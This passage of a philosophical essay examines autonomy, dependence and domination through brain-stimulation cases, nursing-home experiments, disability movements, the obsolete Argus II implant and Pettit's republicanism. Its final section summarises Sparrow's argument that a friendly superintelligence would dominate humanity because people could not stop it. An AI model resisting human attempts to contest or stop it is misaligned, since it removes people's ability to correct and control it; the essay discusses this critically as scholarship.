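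Raz would look at the change in her abilities. She still had her family and her home, and nobody had coerced or manipulated her, but she could no longer make a plan and keep to it. Her situation now resembled that of the woman on the island, whose attention always goes to one thing. Pain may well have occupied the patient's attention in the same way before the operation.

Relational theorists have the least to offer about the craving itself, but they can contribute something about the people she turned to for help. They can distinguish a relative who kept the stimulator from her at her request, and so carried out her decision, from one who kept it against her wishes and overruled her. But she had asked both for it to be kept from her and for it to be given back, and the relative would need something like Frankfurt's or Christman's test to know which request should count.

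The case also shows that locking other people out of a device's settings does not protect every patient. The patient whose drug pump the manufacturer could adjust remotely needed such a lock, but this woman had sole control of her settings, and it ruined two years of her life. She might have done better with a limit that she could set in the morning and could not raise until the next day.

### The patient who chose mania

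In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. He went into hospital three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small brain region involved in movement. Stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts, and could no longer make competent decisions.

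When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between gave him both a clear mind and adequate movement. He could live in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move acceptably and manage everyday tasks.

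The doctors asked him to decide while he was not being stimulated, because they judged him competent in that state. He chose the psychiatric ward, so he entered the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment order.

Frankfurt would count the choice itself as autonomous, because the man wanted to be able to move and wanted that desire to decide the matter. He could accept the grandiose schemes as a side effect without approving of them, as cancer patients accept nausea from chemotherapy. Once the mania returned, however, he might have fully endorsed the schemes too. Frankfurt's test applies to one moment at a time, so it gives the doctors no reason to prefer what the man endorsed in bed to what he endorsed on the ward.

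Christman's account does give the doctors a reason to intervene. The manic desires had a history that the man understood and had agreed to, so he might not have felt alienated from them. But Christman also requires that a person be able to reflect competently, and mania had taken away this ability. The doctors could therefore honour his decision to be stimulated and still stop him from signing away his savings a week later.

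The case also shows that a good process cannot make up for bad options. When the man made his choice, he had the abilities that Raz requires, and his doctors neither coerced nor manipulated him. But his disease had left him with only two forms of institutional care, one of which would take away those abilities. In Raz's terms, he chose autonomously between two lives with little autonomy in them. This may be why the outcome remains disturbing, even though it is hard to name anything the doctors should have done differently.

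Oshana would also judge the choice and the life that followed it separately, but for another reason. On the ward, other people could decide when the man went out, and they controlled his stimulator. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, note that patients can stop taking a drug or ignore a therapist's advice, but depend largely on a doctor to adjust a brain stimulator. They infer that doctors must communicate especially carefully with these patients, and must follow a competent patient's wishes both at the start and when complications arise. For the man on the ward, that could mean turning the stimulation down at agreed intervals and asking him again. He would have to spend those days in bed, so he might reasonably refuse.

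His choice counts against the idea that anyone who values autonomy will put a clear mind first. He may have thought that lying in bed with sound judgement, dependent on nurses for every movement, would leave him less of a life to direct. In the terms used for the cult recruit and the bedridden man, he gave up much of his autonomy to keep his agency. He made that choice autonomously, and his doctors were right to let him.

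Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, describes what the patient kept more precisely by distinguishing operational, strategic and moral levels of autonomy. A robbery victim who hands over his wallet at once is simply reacting, at the operational level, while one who weighs the outcomes and pretends to have no money acts autonomously at the strategic level. Moral autonomy adds responsibility for what one does. Richter holds that patients can delegate the lower levels to a device without endangering their moral autonomy. He also holds that a person whose character has changed gravely under stimulation still acts intentionally and autonomously, though it becomes hard to tell whether her actions are authentic and whether she is responsible for them. On this view, a manic patient may plan a business deal with some skill while his doctors doubt that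 he can be held responsible for it.

Philosophers also disagree about what patients care about in such decisions. Richter reports that Felicitas Kraemer interpreted one patient's choice as mainly about authenticity, while Walter Glannon discussed the same case in terms of autonomy. Richter considers such differences somewhat speculative and objects that Kraemer relied on the testimony of a single patient. Interviewers and patients may also misunderstand each other, because a patient may use "autonomy" to mean managing without help while the interviewer uses it to mean making one's own decisions.

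### How often stimulation changes people

One case is enough to show that a brain implant can separate what a patient wants from what she endorses, but not how often this happens, and ethicists have written repeatedly about a few striking patients. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) searched a literature of more than 1,535 articles for evidence that stimulation changes personality, identity, agency or autonomy. They argued that the idea had become an "unchallenged narrative" in neuroethics, with little primary research behind it. In a reply to critics, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, they added that the error could hurt people. If ethicists frighten patients with unsubstantiated claims and those patients refuse a helpful operation, they hold the ethicists largely responsible for the suffering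 that continues.

In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues agree that ethical claims should be no stronger than the evidence, but they would temper concerns about personality changes rather than dismiss them. They stress that such changes are difficult to investigate and that much depends on a trial's design. A lack of strong evidence for these changes is therefore not strong evidence against them.

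Reviews from 2025 broadly support Gilbert's caution. Of the 77 publications covered by *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were literature reviews, commentaries and similar texts, ten were interview studies, and only two contained quantitative data. A search for ethical writing will find more argument than measurement, but the imbalance is still striking. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* concludes that changes in personality or identity are not the norm and are typically mild and temporary. Many patients attribute them to the easing of their symptoms, lower doses of medication, or getting used to being able to do things again.

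By contrast, in a small study from the same year, *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, patients with Parkinson's disease and their close relatives agreed that the patients had become less conscientious and more neurotic after treatment, though they disagreed about some details. But only 17 of the 32 participants had brain stimulation. The other 15 had pumps that deliver levodopa, the standard Parkinson's drug, so electrodes cannot explain the changes in those patients. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* notes that Parkinson's drugs and the progress of the disease can both alter a person's traits. Comparing patients before and after an operation may therefore measure the combined effects of several causes.

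The number of changes would not show how bad they are. Leentjens and colleagues observe that divorce and widowhood also force people to revise how they understand themselves, and they think it matters most whether patients experience a change as disruptive or liberating. For someone whose compulsions have dominated her life since adolescence, a change of character may be much of the benefit. This standard is sensible for most patients, but it has the same weakness as Frankfurt's account because it relies on how a patient feels about the change, and a manic patient may well feel liberated.

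Interviews with patients suggest that this weakness is real but easy to exaggerate. For *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015) interviewed 18 people who had received stimulation for the disorder. Several reported memory problems or trouble finding words. Seven had been mildly manic for about two days, usually after an increase in voltage. Most enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, although two found their energy and high spirits a bit too much. They were presumably back in their usual mood when they said this, so the mania alone does not explain the wish. People can want to feel better than they normally do even when they are thinking clearly.

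### Verdicts on the five arrangements

The accounts differ more on the teacher's five arrangements than on the clinical cases, because in the later arrangements the system acts on her choices and then on her judgement of those choices. The table shows whether she would count as autonomous under each arrangement. Oshana represents the relational theorists because her version makes social standing a requirement.

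| Arrangement | Frankfurt | Christman | Raz | Oshana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A device stops her pain | Yes | Yes | Yes, and she gains options | Yes, unless others can switch it off at will |
| 2. A system does chores on her instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can dismiss it |
| 3. It plans her days unless she objects | Yes, if she wants to live by its plans | Yes, if she would not disown the habits it gives her | Yes, while she really uses her power to choose | Yes, if her objections always take effect |
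| 4. It decides her work and company, usually well | Yes, if she is wholeheartedly behind this | Only if she accepts it after undistorted reflection | No, because she no longer chooses how to live | No, because she can't overrule it |
| 5. It adjusts her mood so that she is content | Yes, if the contentment brings endorsement | No, because it distorts her reflection | No, because it manipulates her | No |

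Raz can refuse the fourth arrangement even though his theory of authority allows people to follow a better judge on some matters. A system that chooses both her career and her friends leaves her the author of very little of her life.

Frankfurt's answer to the last arrangement is the least credible in the table. He explained endorsement partly as satisfaction, the absence of any urge to change, and a system that adjusts the teacher's mood could produce that absence directly. His defenders could say that a contented person has not necessarily endorsed anything, since the teacher might feel pleasant all day without ever forming a view about her desires, but his own explanation of endorsement weakens this defense. His account still does well with the woman who begged to have her stimulator taken away, because she was still unhappy about her craving during stimulation, but it fails when the technology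 removes that unhappiness too.

The teacher might try to make the last arrangement her own by choosing it in advance with a clear mind, as the man with Parkinson's disease chose his mania. Frankfurt and Christman could both accept that decision as hers. But the man gave up his judgement because he had no other way to move, whereas she could stop at the first arrangement and be free of pain with her judgement intact, so her friends would have good reason to ask what she expected to gain from the last one.

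## When depending on help reduces agency

Help sometimes leaves people less able to run their own lives, but the amount of help someone needs is a poor guide to when this happens. Once a system carries the teacher's shopping and plans her days, she depends on it to function as she now does. Many people would count this as a loss even if she is out of pain and glad of the help, because they assume that the more help a person needs, the less free she is.

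### Why needing help is not a loss in itself

Nobody learns to think for herself without help. In his book *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre criticised Western moral philosophy for neglecting human vulnerability, a criticism that *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability* (2002) discusses. According to a review of the book, also titled *Dependent Rational Animals* (2000), he reasoned that children need teachers who are generous enough to encourage them to think independently, and that adults need discussion with others to find mistakes in their own reasoning. MacIntyre concluded that people need virtues for reasoning independently, such as courage and wisdom, and virtues for acknowledging how much they depend on others. In a passage that For Work / Against Work reproduces, he adds that people can acquire and exercise these virtues only within relationships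 of giving and receiving.

MacIntyre shows that depending on others can make people more independent. A pupil who relies on a good teacher, for example, will need her less each year. This is a stronger defense of dependence than the fact that everyone depends on others, since everyone also falls ill and illness is still harmful. But his argument is less reassuring when a helper makes people more dependent over time, or when people will always need help.

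The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay starts with people who will always need help. The New York Review of Books describes her daughter Sesha, who has cerebral palsy and severe cognitive disabilities. Sesha will never walk or talk, needs others to wash and feed her, and cannot tell them where she hurts when she is ill. Kittay (1995) argues that such dependence shows that a society of independent equals is a fiction. She adds that who gives the care often matters as much as the care itself. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, she objects to theories of justice that tie dignity to independence, and proposes treating assistance as a resource instead of a limitation. She calls people without disabilities only "temporarily abled".

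*Private Dependence, Public Personhood* (2014) argues that Kittay treats care relationships as private matters that come before politics, and proposes starting instead from the disabled person's standing as a citizen. Activists with disabilities had already made a similar political demand for control over their help, which good care does not guarantee.

The independent living movement grew up in the United States in the 1970s. Its members objected to a model of rehabilitation in which, as the National Council on Independent Living describes it, professionals had control and the goal was for patients to do as much as possible for themselves. In *The Independent Living Movement*, the sociologist Irving Zola (1988), who had trouble walking, recalled that once people like him had managed to climb a flight of stairs, through fear and pain, professionals told them they must always climb stairs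 to preserve their strength and independence. Zola thought the real issue was who had the right to make which decisions about the quality of their lives. A man who needs all morning to dress himself may be too tired to go to work, and he could reasonably think himself more independent if he paid an assistant to dress him.

International human rights guidance has since adopted this idea. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 5* (2017) defines independent living as having the means to make all the decisions about one's life, not solely as the ability to carry out daily activities without help. Under this guidance, disabled people should control the money for their personal assistance, recruit and train their assistants, and decide when and how the assistants work.

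Even so, the movement regarded some dependence as harmful. In *Independent Living Models*, Lex Frieden (1980) defined independent living programmes as ones that increase self-determination and "minimize unnecessary dependence on others". He reported a 1978 survey of more than 450 American programmes that claimed to provide services for independent living. Only 35 met this definition, and only 12 met a stricter one that required control by the disabled people they served. Receiving help at home does not guarantee control either. The British activist Vic Finkelstein warned that moving services into people's homes could make disabled people more passive, because experts would always be there to solve their problems. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities likewise counts a private home as an institution if, for example, the person living there has a rigid routine and no influence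 over who helps her.

### Deciding and carrying out

The movement's definition relies on a distinction that the ethicist Bart Collopy drew in 1988, one of six he made within autonomy in long-term care. Decisional autonomy is making a decision oneself, and executional autonomy is carrying it out oneself. Health Care Ethics USA applies his terms to frail elderly patients who can make decisions but are too weak to act on them. A nurse who overlooks the distinction might start choosing clothes for a resident who cannot dress herself, when the nurse could do the buttons and leave the choice to her. *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes* reports that researchers on nursing homes have concentrated on these two kinds of autonomy.

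Collopy's distinction between deciding and doing is less clear in practice, because people often decide what they want while doing it. A gardener who tells an assistant where to plant a rose has made a decision, but if she were digging, she might notice that the soil is wet and choose another spot. Agich (2003), in *Dependence and Autonomy in Old Age*, argues that liberal accounts of autonomy and individual rights are insufficient for long-term care. One reason to agree with him is that a resident may be offered choices all day and still be unable to make the small adjustments that made her routine her own. The distinction still holds, but it fits tasks like fastening buttons better than tasks like gardening.

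"The Extended Mind" (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that a tool can be part of the person who uses it. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address in it is one of his beliefs even before he looks. For this to be true, they required that he always have the notebook with him, consult it easily, trust its contents automatically, and have endorsed the entries in the past. If they are right, Otto relies on his notebook much as Inga relies on her brain, and nobody thinks needing her brain makes Inga less independent.

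Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers mistake a close connection to the mind for being part of it. A notebook may constantly affect Otto's thinking without being part of that thinking. Whoever is right, taking away Otto's notebook would harm him in much the same way as damaging his memory, so other people have strong reasons to leave it alone. But the automatic trust that supposedly makes the notebook part of his mind also makes him easy to deceive. If a nephew changed an entry, Otto would act on it without suspicion. Inga can misremember too, but nobody else can directly edit her memory.

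### The nursing-home experiments

Some research suggests that help can harm people when it leaves them nothing to decide. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin proposed that many nursing-home residents were frail partly because they lived in a "virtually decision-free environment". If so, some of that frailty might be reversible.

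Langer and Rodin tested this at a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, they selected two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a treatment to each. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves and offered them choices, and each resident received a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and nurses cared for the plants. Student notes in Get Revising's *PY2-Langer and Rodin* list groups of 47 and 44 people. The residents with more responsibility became more alert and active and reported feeling better than the others.

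This is a striking result for such a small change, but the design was weak. Langer and Rodin assigned the treatments by floor rather than by individual, so a kinder nurse on the fourth floor could have produced some of the difference. The World Database of Happiness also lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%. Residents on the fourth floor both made decisions and watered plants, so the experiment cannot show whether deciding or doing helped them, which matters to anyone who accepts Collopy's distinction.

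Rodin and Langer went back eighteen months later and reported in 1977 that the benefits had lasted and that fewer residents of the fourth floor had died. The claim about deaths became famous, but it rested on a statistical error. They published a correction in 1978, and the corrected difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so chance could plausibly explain it. The original claim continued to circulate, and Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) repeated it.

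Richard Schulz (1976) tested the effects of control separately from those of knowing what will happen, which often comes with it. He arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. One group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. A second group had no say but knew when to expect the visitor, a third received visits at unpredictable times, and a fourth received none. The first two groups did better than the others on measures of health and activity, but deciding about the visits brought no measurable benefit beyond knowing when they would happen.

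The visits ended with the study, and Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) later found that the two groups that had improved declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other two stayed roughly stable. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents kept their gains because the administrator had encouraged them to see control as their own, whereas the visited residents' benefit depended on someone else and then stopped. The groups were small, and some residents may simply have missed a visitor they liked. Still, the result suggests that anyone who gives a dependent person something good should plan for what happens when it ends.

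Later studies have repeated parts of the Connecticut experiment. *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, in the World Database of Happiness, describes three groups among 40 residents of an Ohio home. One group heard a message about making their own decisions and took charge of bird feeders at their windows, another heard that staff were responsible for their happiness, and the third was a control group. Because the first group got both the message and the feeders, any benefit could have come from the birds. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared two groups of 14 and found higher self-esteem and a greater sense of competence among residents who were encouraged to take control and given real chances to do so. In a new care home in south-west England, 27 residents on one floor helped choose the décor, and over the following months they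 reported better wellbeing and used the shared rooms more than before.

These experiments make it fairly likely that having no decisions to make is bad for people's spirits and engagement. They are weak evidence that this shortens lives. They do not show that accepting help is harmful, because residents on both floors of the Connecticut nursing home relied on its staff.

### Four tests for harmful dependence

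Depending on help reduces a person's agency when it leaves her less able to form aims and act on them than she could reasonably expect to be with help on better terms. Comparing her situation with having no help would set the standard too low, because a man who cannot get out of bed alone would gain from almost any assistant, even one who bullied him. We can identify better terms by asking four questions.

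The independent living movement demands that disabled people be able to direct the help they receive. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities allows people to choose how much control to exercise over their assistants. A woman who tells her assistant to cook whatever he likes still directs the help if she can change her mind later.

A person has to be able to refuse help without being punished, for example by losing the rest of her care. An assistant might follow all her instructions about how to give a bath but insist on giving it at six o'clock. The residents in Connecticut could hardly refuse to live in an institution, but they could turn down a film or a plant.

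Depending on help can reduce a person's agency when she has no way to replace it. Everyone needs food, but most people have more than one way to get it. Schulz's residents could not find themselves new student visitors when the study ended. *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability* opens with a harsher case. Afghan widows supported their children by working in bakeries run by relief organisations, and when the Taliban ordered women out of the workforce in 1996, it made no exception for them. When officials came to close one bakery, a widow asked them to poison her and her five children, because that would be quicker than starving.

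*Can she notice when it goes wrong?* Otto cannot tell if his nephew changes the notebook. This question matters most, because a person who does not know that something is wrong has no reason to redirect, refuse or replace the help. A person who cannot replace the help is also less able to refuse it, because refusing means going without.

A critic could object that these tests count too many kinds of dependence as harmful, since a person with diabetes cannot refuse insulin and live, and nobody can replace air. Keywords, an essay on dependency, remarks that we might as well decry our dependence on air as our reliance on government services. But nobody owns the air or sets conditions on its supply, whereas officials can close an office. A patient who chooses her own doses, checks her blood sugar and can buy from several pharmacies depends completely on insulin but still passes most of the tests.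 Failing one test shows where she is vulnerable, and the dependence does serious harm when she fails several together.

Sesha is a harder case because she cannot direct her care. Gerben DeJong, writing on the Independent Living Institute's site, observes that the movement's early leaders mostly had conditions such as spinal cord injuries, and that the movement struggled to include people less able to direct themselves. Someone who knows Sesha well can ask the questions for her and treat a turned head or a cry as a refusal. That protects her from bad care, but it does not enable her to direct her own life. Kittay is right that good care for Sesha is valuable anyway, so the tests should never decide who deserves help or whether the help is worth giving.

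The opposite objection is that the tests are too lenient, because someone might pass all four while losing an ability through disuse. Researchers have begun to measure this loss, called deskilling, in people who use AI. Zola's experience is a reason not to count every such loss as harmful, since he and others were made to keep climbing stairs to preserve an ability they might gladly have given up. A lost ability matters to agency when the person needed it to pass one of the tests. A man who can no longer cook may still eat well, but if he has forgotten what his medicines are for, he will not notice when someone gives him the wrong ones.

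### Chores, meals and plans

Under the second of the five arrangements, the teacher directs the system that does her chores, and she can refuse its help by not asking. If it brings the wrong bread, she will see the mistake. Whether she can replace it depends on things outside the flat, such as whether another company or a neighbour could do the work. If she has a reasonable substitute, she loses no agency even though she depends on the system a good deal.

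In "In the Hands of Machines?" (2006), Robert and Linda Sparrow argued that robots could not meet old people's social and emotional needs, and that even a floor-cleaning robot would deprive some of them of a human cleaner's company. Amanda and Noel Sharkey shared the worry about human contact in "Granny and the Robots" (2012), but thought that robots could also give old people more independence.

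My Spoon, a feeding robot from the Japanese company Secom, is a small arm that lifts food from a tray to the mouth of someone who cannot use her hands. With a joystick, she can choose each mouthful and eat at her own speed, which a hurried nurse may not allow. If she has to take whatever food comes next, she has much less control over the meal. She can still refuse a mouthful by keeping her mouth shut, but she can no longer choose to be fed by a person if her nursing home has dismissed the staff who used to do it. She will notice dropped food, but she may not notice that she has been eating less for a month, which an attentive nurse might see.

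The same robot could therefore increase her agency in one home and reduce it in another. It could also pass every test and still leave her eating alone. The Sparrows are right to count that as a loss, but it is a loss of company rather than agency, and a person who directs her own help might reasonably prefer to eat alone. The Sharkeys also considered robots that would step in to prevent accidents, for example by stopping an old person from doing something dangerous at home. A robot that physically held her back would fail the test of refusal whenever she objected, however many falls it prevented.

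The third arrangement, in which the system plans the teacher's days and answers her mail unless she objects, is more doubtful. She can change any item, so in principle she directs it. But the Connecticut experiment suggests, if its result is sound, that what people are encouraged to do matters as well as what they are allowed to do. If a finished plan appears every morning with a single button to accept it, the teacher may be in much the same position as the residents whose nurses watered the plants. She can easily refuse a particular lunch, but refusing the whole plan would be harder after a few years, because she would be out of practice at planning and the system would hold the details of her commitments.

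She is also less likely to notice mistakes. A wrong loaf of bread is easy to see, but if the system declines an invitation from a former colleague, the plan will show only a free evening, and she would have to remember the colleague to object. It would help if she had a daily list of what the system declined, planned one week a month herself, and kept her calendar in a form that another system could read. The third arrangement could pass the tests for someone who took these steps. Otherwise, she might approve every plan for a year and see less and less of the people she would have chosen to see.

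## Domination by those who control a technology

A person can get exactly the help she wants and still have it only for as long as somebody else allows. The patient with the remotely adjustable drug pump was complaining about this kind of domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere at will and that one cannot check, whether or not it does interfere. The idea goes back to ancient Rome. The philosopher Philip Pettit developed its best-known modern form in *Republicanism* (1997), arguing that to be free is to live without domination.

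### The kindly master

Many English-speaking philosophers follow Isaiah Berlin in understanding political freedom as non-interference, which means that people are free as long as nobody gets in the way of their choices. Berlin pictured a person's options as doors and held that she is free if they are all open, including the ones she doesn't want to go through. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who has left every door open but could shut any of them whenever he liked, so she can go where she wants only because he lets her.

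The traditional example is a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. Berlin's view implies that this slave has a good deal of freedom, since nobody interferes with him. It also implies that if he learned to read his master's moods and flattered him so well that the master interfered even less, he would have made himself freer, which seems absurd. John Danaher calls this the ingratiation argument in IEET's *Freedom*. The slave is better off than he was, but he still needs his master's permission for everything he does. Frederick Douglass, a former slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes in explaining Pettit's view.

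Under Pettit's 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere at will in choices the other is in a position to make.

Interfering with a choice means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving someone about it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, adds that domination requires the powerful party to know that it can interfere, but the person under its power need not know. An employer who knew he could sack a woman for her political opinions dominated her even if she learned of this only years later.

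A party can interfere at will if neither the people affected nor any reliable rule controls what it does. Pettit gives an example of a power that is controlled. Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it until twenty-four hours after she asks, even if she pleads for it sooner. Bob can keep her from drinking tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the key back tomorrow.

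The condition that a person must be in a position to make the choice matters especially for technology that relieves suffering. Pettit holds that someone who is unable to take an option is not even a candidate for freedom in that choice. A device that gives her the ability therefore also gives its maker something to control. He also notes that ill health can put people at the mercy of others, so the same device may free a patient from a bullying carer and make her subject to a company.

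Not every such power makes someone an unfree person. Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind, moving about, and choosing one's work and company. He thinks people have enough protection for these liberties when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

### Interference that never happens

Critics object that Pettit counts merely possible interference as a loss of freedom. They argue that a slave whose master will never interfere has lost no freedom, and that if the master might interfere, the slave's real problem is the risk. On this view, non-domination is only a confusing name for being safe from interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this suspicion back to William Paley in 1785.

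*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) replies that protection has to work whatever the powerful party wants. In an invented example, a slave's master has a one in a hundred chance of turning cruel this year, and nothing would stop him if he did. A free woman's neighbour is as likely as not to wish her harm, but the law would stop him ninety-eight times in a hundred. The slave and the woman each face a one per cent risk of interference. If both men turn hostile, however, the slave's risk rises to a hundred per cent and the woman's only to two. Lovett and Pettit care about this second comparison. They still consider probability, but they want interference to be unlikely even when the powerful party is hostile, however improbable that hostility is.

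Another form of the objection is that if possible interference were enough for domination, everyone would dominate everyone else, since any stranger on a railway platform could push a passenger onto the track. Thomas Simpson extends this to groups, arguing that any set of people who could gang up on someone would dominate her. Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible and ask only for enough to remove the reason for fear or deference. Passengers do not flatter strangers to stay alive, and a stranger who pushed one would face the police and the courts, while nobody would hold the master to account.

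Pettit's reply shows that domination differs from risk, since the slave and the woman run the same risk but only the slave has a master. It does not show that domination is always worse. If a device is reliable and its maker could switch it off but almost certainly won't, a patient could sensibly prefer it to an unreliable device that nobody else controls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats republican freedom as one good among others, and for someone in pain it may not be the most urgent.

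### The Argus II

The Californian company Second Sight Medical Products made the Argus II retinal implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processing unit, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 pixels. The glasses beamed this pattern to an implant in the eye, whose electrodes sent it as signals to the brain. Users saw a very simple picture in black, white and grey.

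Even this much sight could be valuable. Terry Byland told Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022) that he could see people move their arms and heads, and could make out windows and doors when there was enough contrast. He could also see the white stripes of a crosswalk, so he knew he was staying inside them as he crossed, and he said the implant made him more independent. Ross Doerr, who received his in 2019, remembered seeing Christmas tree lights that winter. These are a few users' recollections. Some other users suffered infections or detached retinas, and some had the implant removed.

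More than 350 people received Second Sight's bionic eye implant, the Argus II. *How an investigation gave voice to people whose bionic eye implants went obsolete* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) describes a year-long inquiry into what happened to them. In 2018 Second Sight began a trial of a brain implant, Orion, which it hoped would help people with more kinds of blindness. In July 2019 it wrote to Argus II users that it would stop making their device, but promised that the level of support would not change for years to come. It ran out of money the following March. According to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*, the company announced it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees.

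The company did not tell its users. Doerr had been looking forward to a software upgrade. He learned it was not coming when he rang his rehabilitation therapist, who had just lost her job. Second Sight did not write to users about its spare glasses and processing units until Strickland and Harris began asking questions. Nobody could repair the part inside the eye. Byland's system still worked in 2022, and he said he was fine "as long as nothing goes wrong." Doerr's doctor wanted to investigate a possible brain tumour, but Doerr could not find out whether an MRI would be safe with the implant.

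Not all of the harm to Second Sight's patients came from domination. Barbara Campbell's implant failed in 2013 while she was changing trains in the New York subway, and it never worked again. The company was still in business, so she suffered because she depended on a machine that broke. By March 2020, Second Sight had little power left to exercise at will, since it could hardly have paid for full support even if it had wanted to.

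Pettit's conditions better fit the earlier years, when the implants were working and the company was solvent. Users relied on Second Sight for parts, software and technical advice, and the company could decide how long to provide them. Harris told Science Friday that it was unclear who was legally responsible for supporting the device. The choices at stake included walking safely through a city, which is plausibly a basic liberty. Byland spoke warmly of the staff, whom he had known since 2005, and said they had tried their best. The company therefore resembled the kindly master, and its users could go on seeing as long as it remained willing and able to help them.

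Pettit counts removing an option as interference, so a company interferes with people when it withholds a part nobody else can supply. A critic could answer that a company ending a service interferes with nobody, any more than a baker does by closing his shop, but the baker's customers can buy bread elsewhere. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who disputes much of Pettit's theory, reduces interference to invading someone's body or property or leaving her with worse choices than she is entitled to. The letter of July 2019 matters a good deal by his standard, because a promise of support gives people some claim to it. The company also misled them about their options by leaving that promise uncorrected when they could have been looking for other help.

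### Keeping the sight and removing the power

A lock on the settings would protect the patient with the drug pump, but it would not have helped the Argus II users, because Second Sight put their sight at risk merely by ending support for their devices. Anders Sandberg compares their situation to the "bricking" of smart products, which stop working when the maker stops supporting them, and asks what a company owes to people when its device has become part of them.

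A legal right to repair would let users take broken glasses or processing units to an outside technician, and would require the maker to supply the necessary parts, manuals and software. Users would no longer need the company's permission to keep their equipment working. But the right would not help with a failed implant in the eye. And with only a few hundred users worldwide, few technicians would find the work worth learning.

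Guaranteed support would deal with the cost. A promise from the company is not enough because, as Doerr pointed out, lifetime support means the life of the company that promises it. The money would have to be out of the company's reach before the first operation, for example in a trust that users could take to court. The trustees would then have a duty to pay for repairs, and users' sight would no longer depend on whether the company still thought them worth supporting.

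Open specifications would let another firm or a university build replacement parts, and would help a radiologist judge whether a scan was safe. A company protecting its trade secrets could leave the designs with a third party, who would release them if the company stopped supporting the device. Details that would let someone send commands to an implant should go only to qualified repairers, because anyone who could take over the device could dominate its user.

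The three remedies work best together, since a repairer needs money, the designs and legal permission. But they would make devices more expensive and might stop a small company from developing one. A blind person could reasonably prefer sight that depends on a company to no sight, so regulators would need to set the guarantee at a level small companies can afford.

Pettit distinguishes "independency", which is not depending on another's will, from "independence", which suggests needing nothing from anyone. The remedies would give Argus II users a good measure of independency, but users would still need engineers and surgeons. Habit or a lack of alternatives can also keep people using a technology when nobody has power over them, but these remedies address only the power of an identifiable party.

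### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

Second Sight was run by people, who can go bankrupt, change their minds or lose interest. An AI system might be more constant. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might one day take control, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers who share this fear have tried to work out how to make AI friendly, so that it would reliably care about human interests. Robert Sparrow, one of the two critics of care robots, argues in "Friendly AI will still be our master" (2023) that even if these researchers succeeded, people would be unfree under a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every intellectual field. His argument has five premises.

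1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence would have the power to interfere in human choices.
3. Making it friendly would change what it wanted to do, but not what it was able to do.
4. A power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest its decisions and stop it when its reasons fail to convince them.
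5. People could not stop a superintelligence, because it could use its greater intelligence to defeat their attempts.

Sparrow concludes that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity as a kind owner dominates a pet. He expects people would pander to it, much as a slave studies his master's moods. He thinks people's loss of freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might produce such a system.

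The conclusion about freedom follows from the premises. The most speculative premises concern the system's power, and Sparrow borrows them from the writers he criticises. He admits that he cannot tell whether superintelligence is likely. But anyone who thinks such a machine must be friendly because nobody could restrain it already accepts his premise that people could not stop it.

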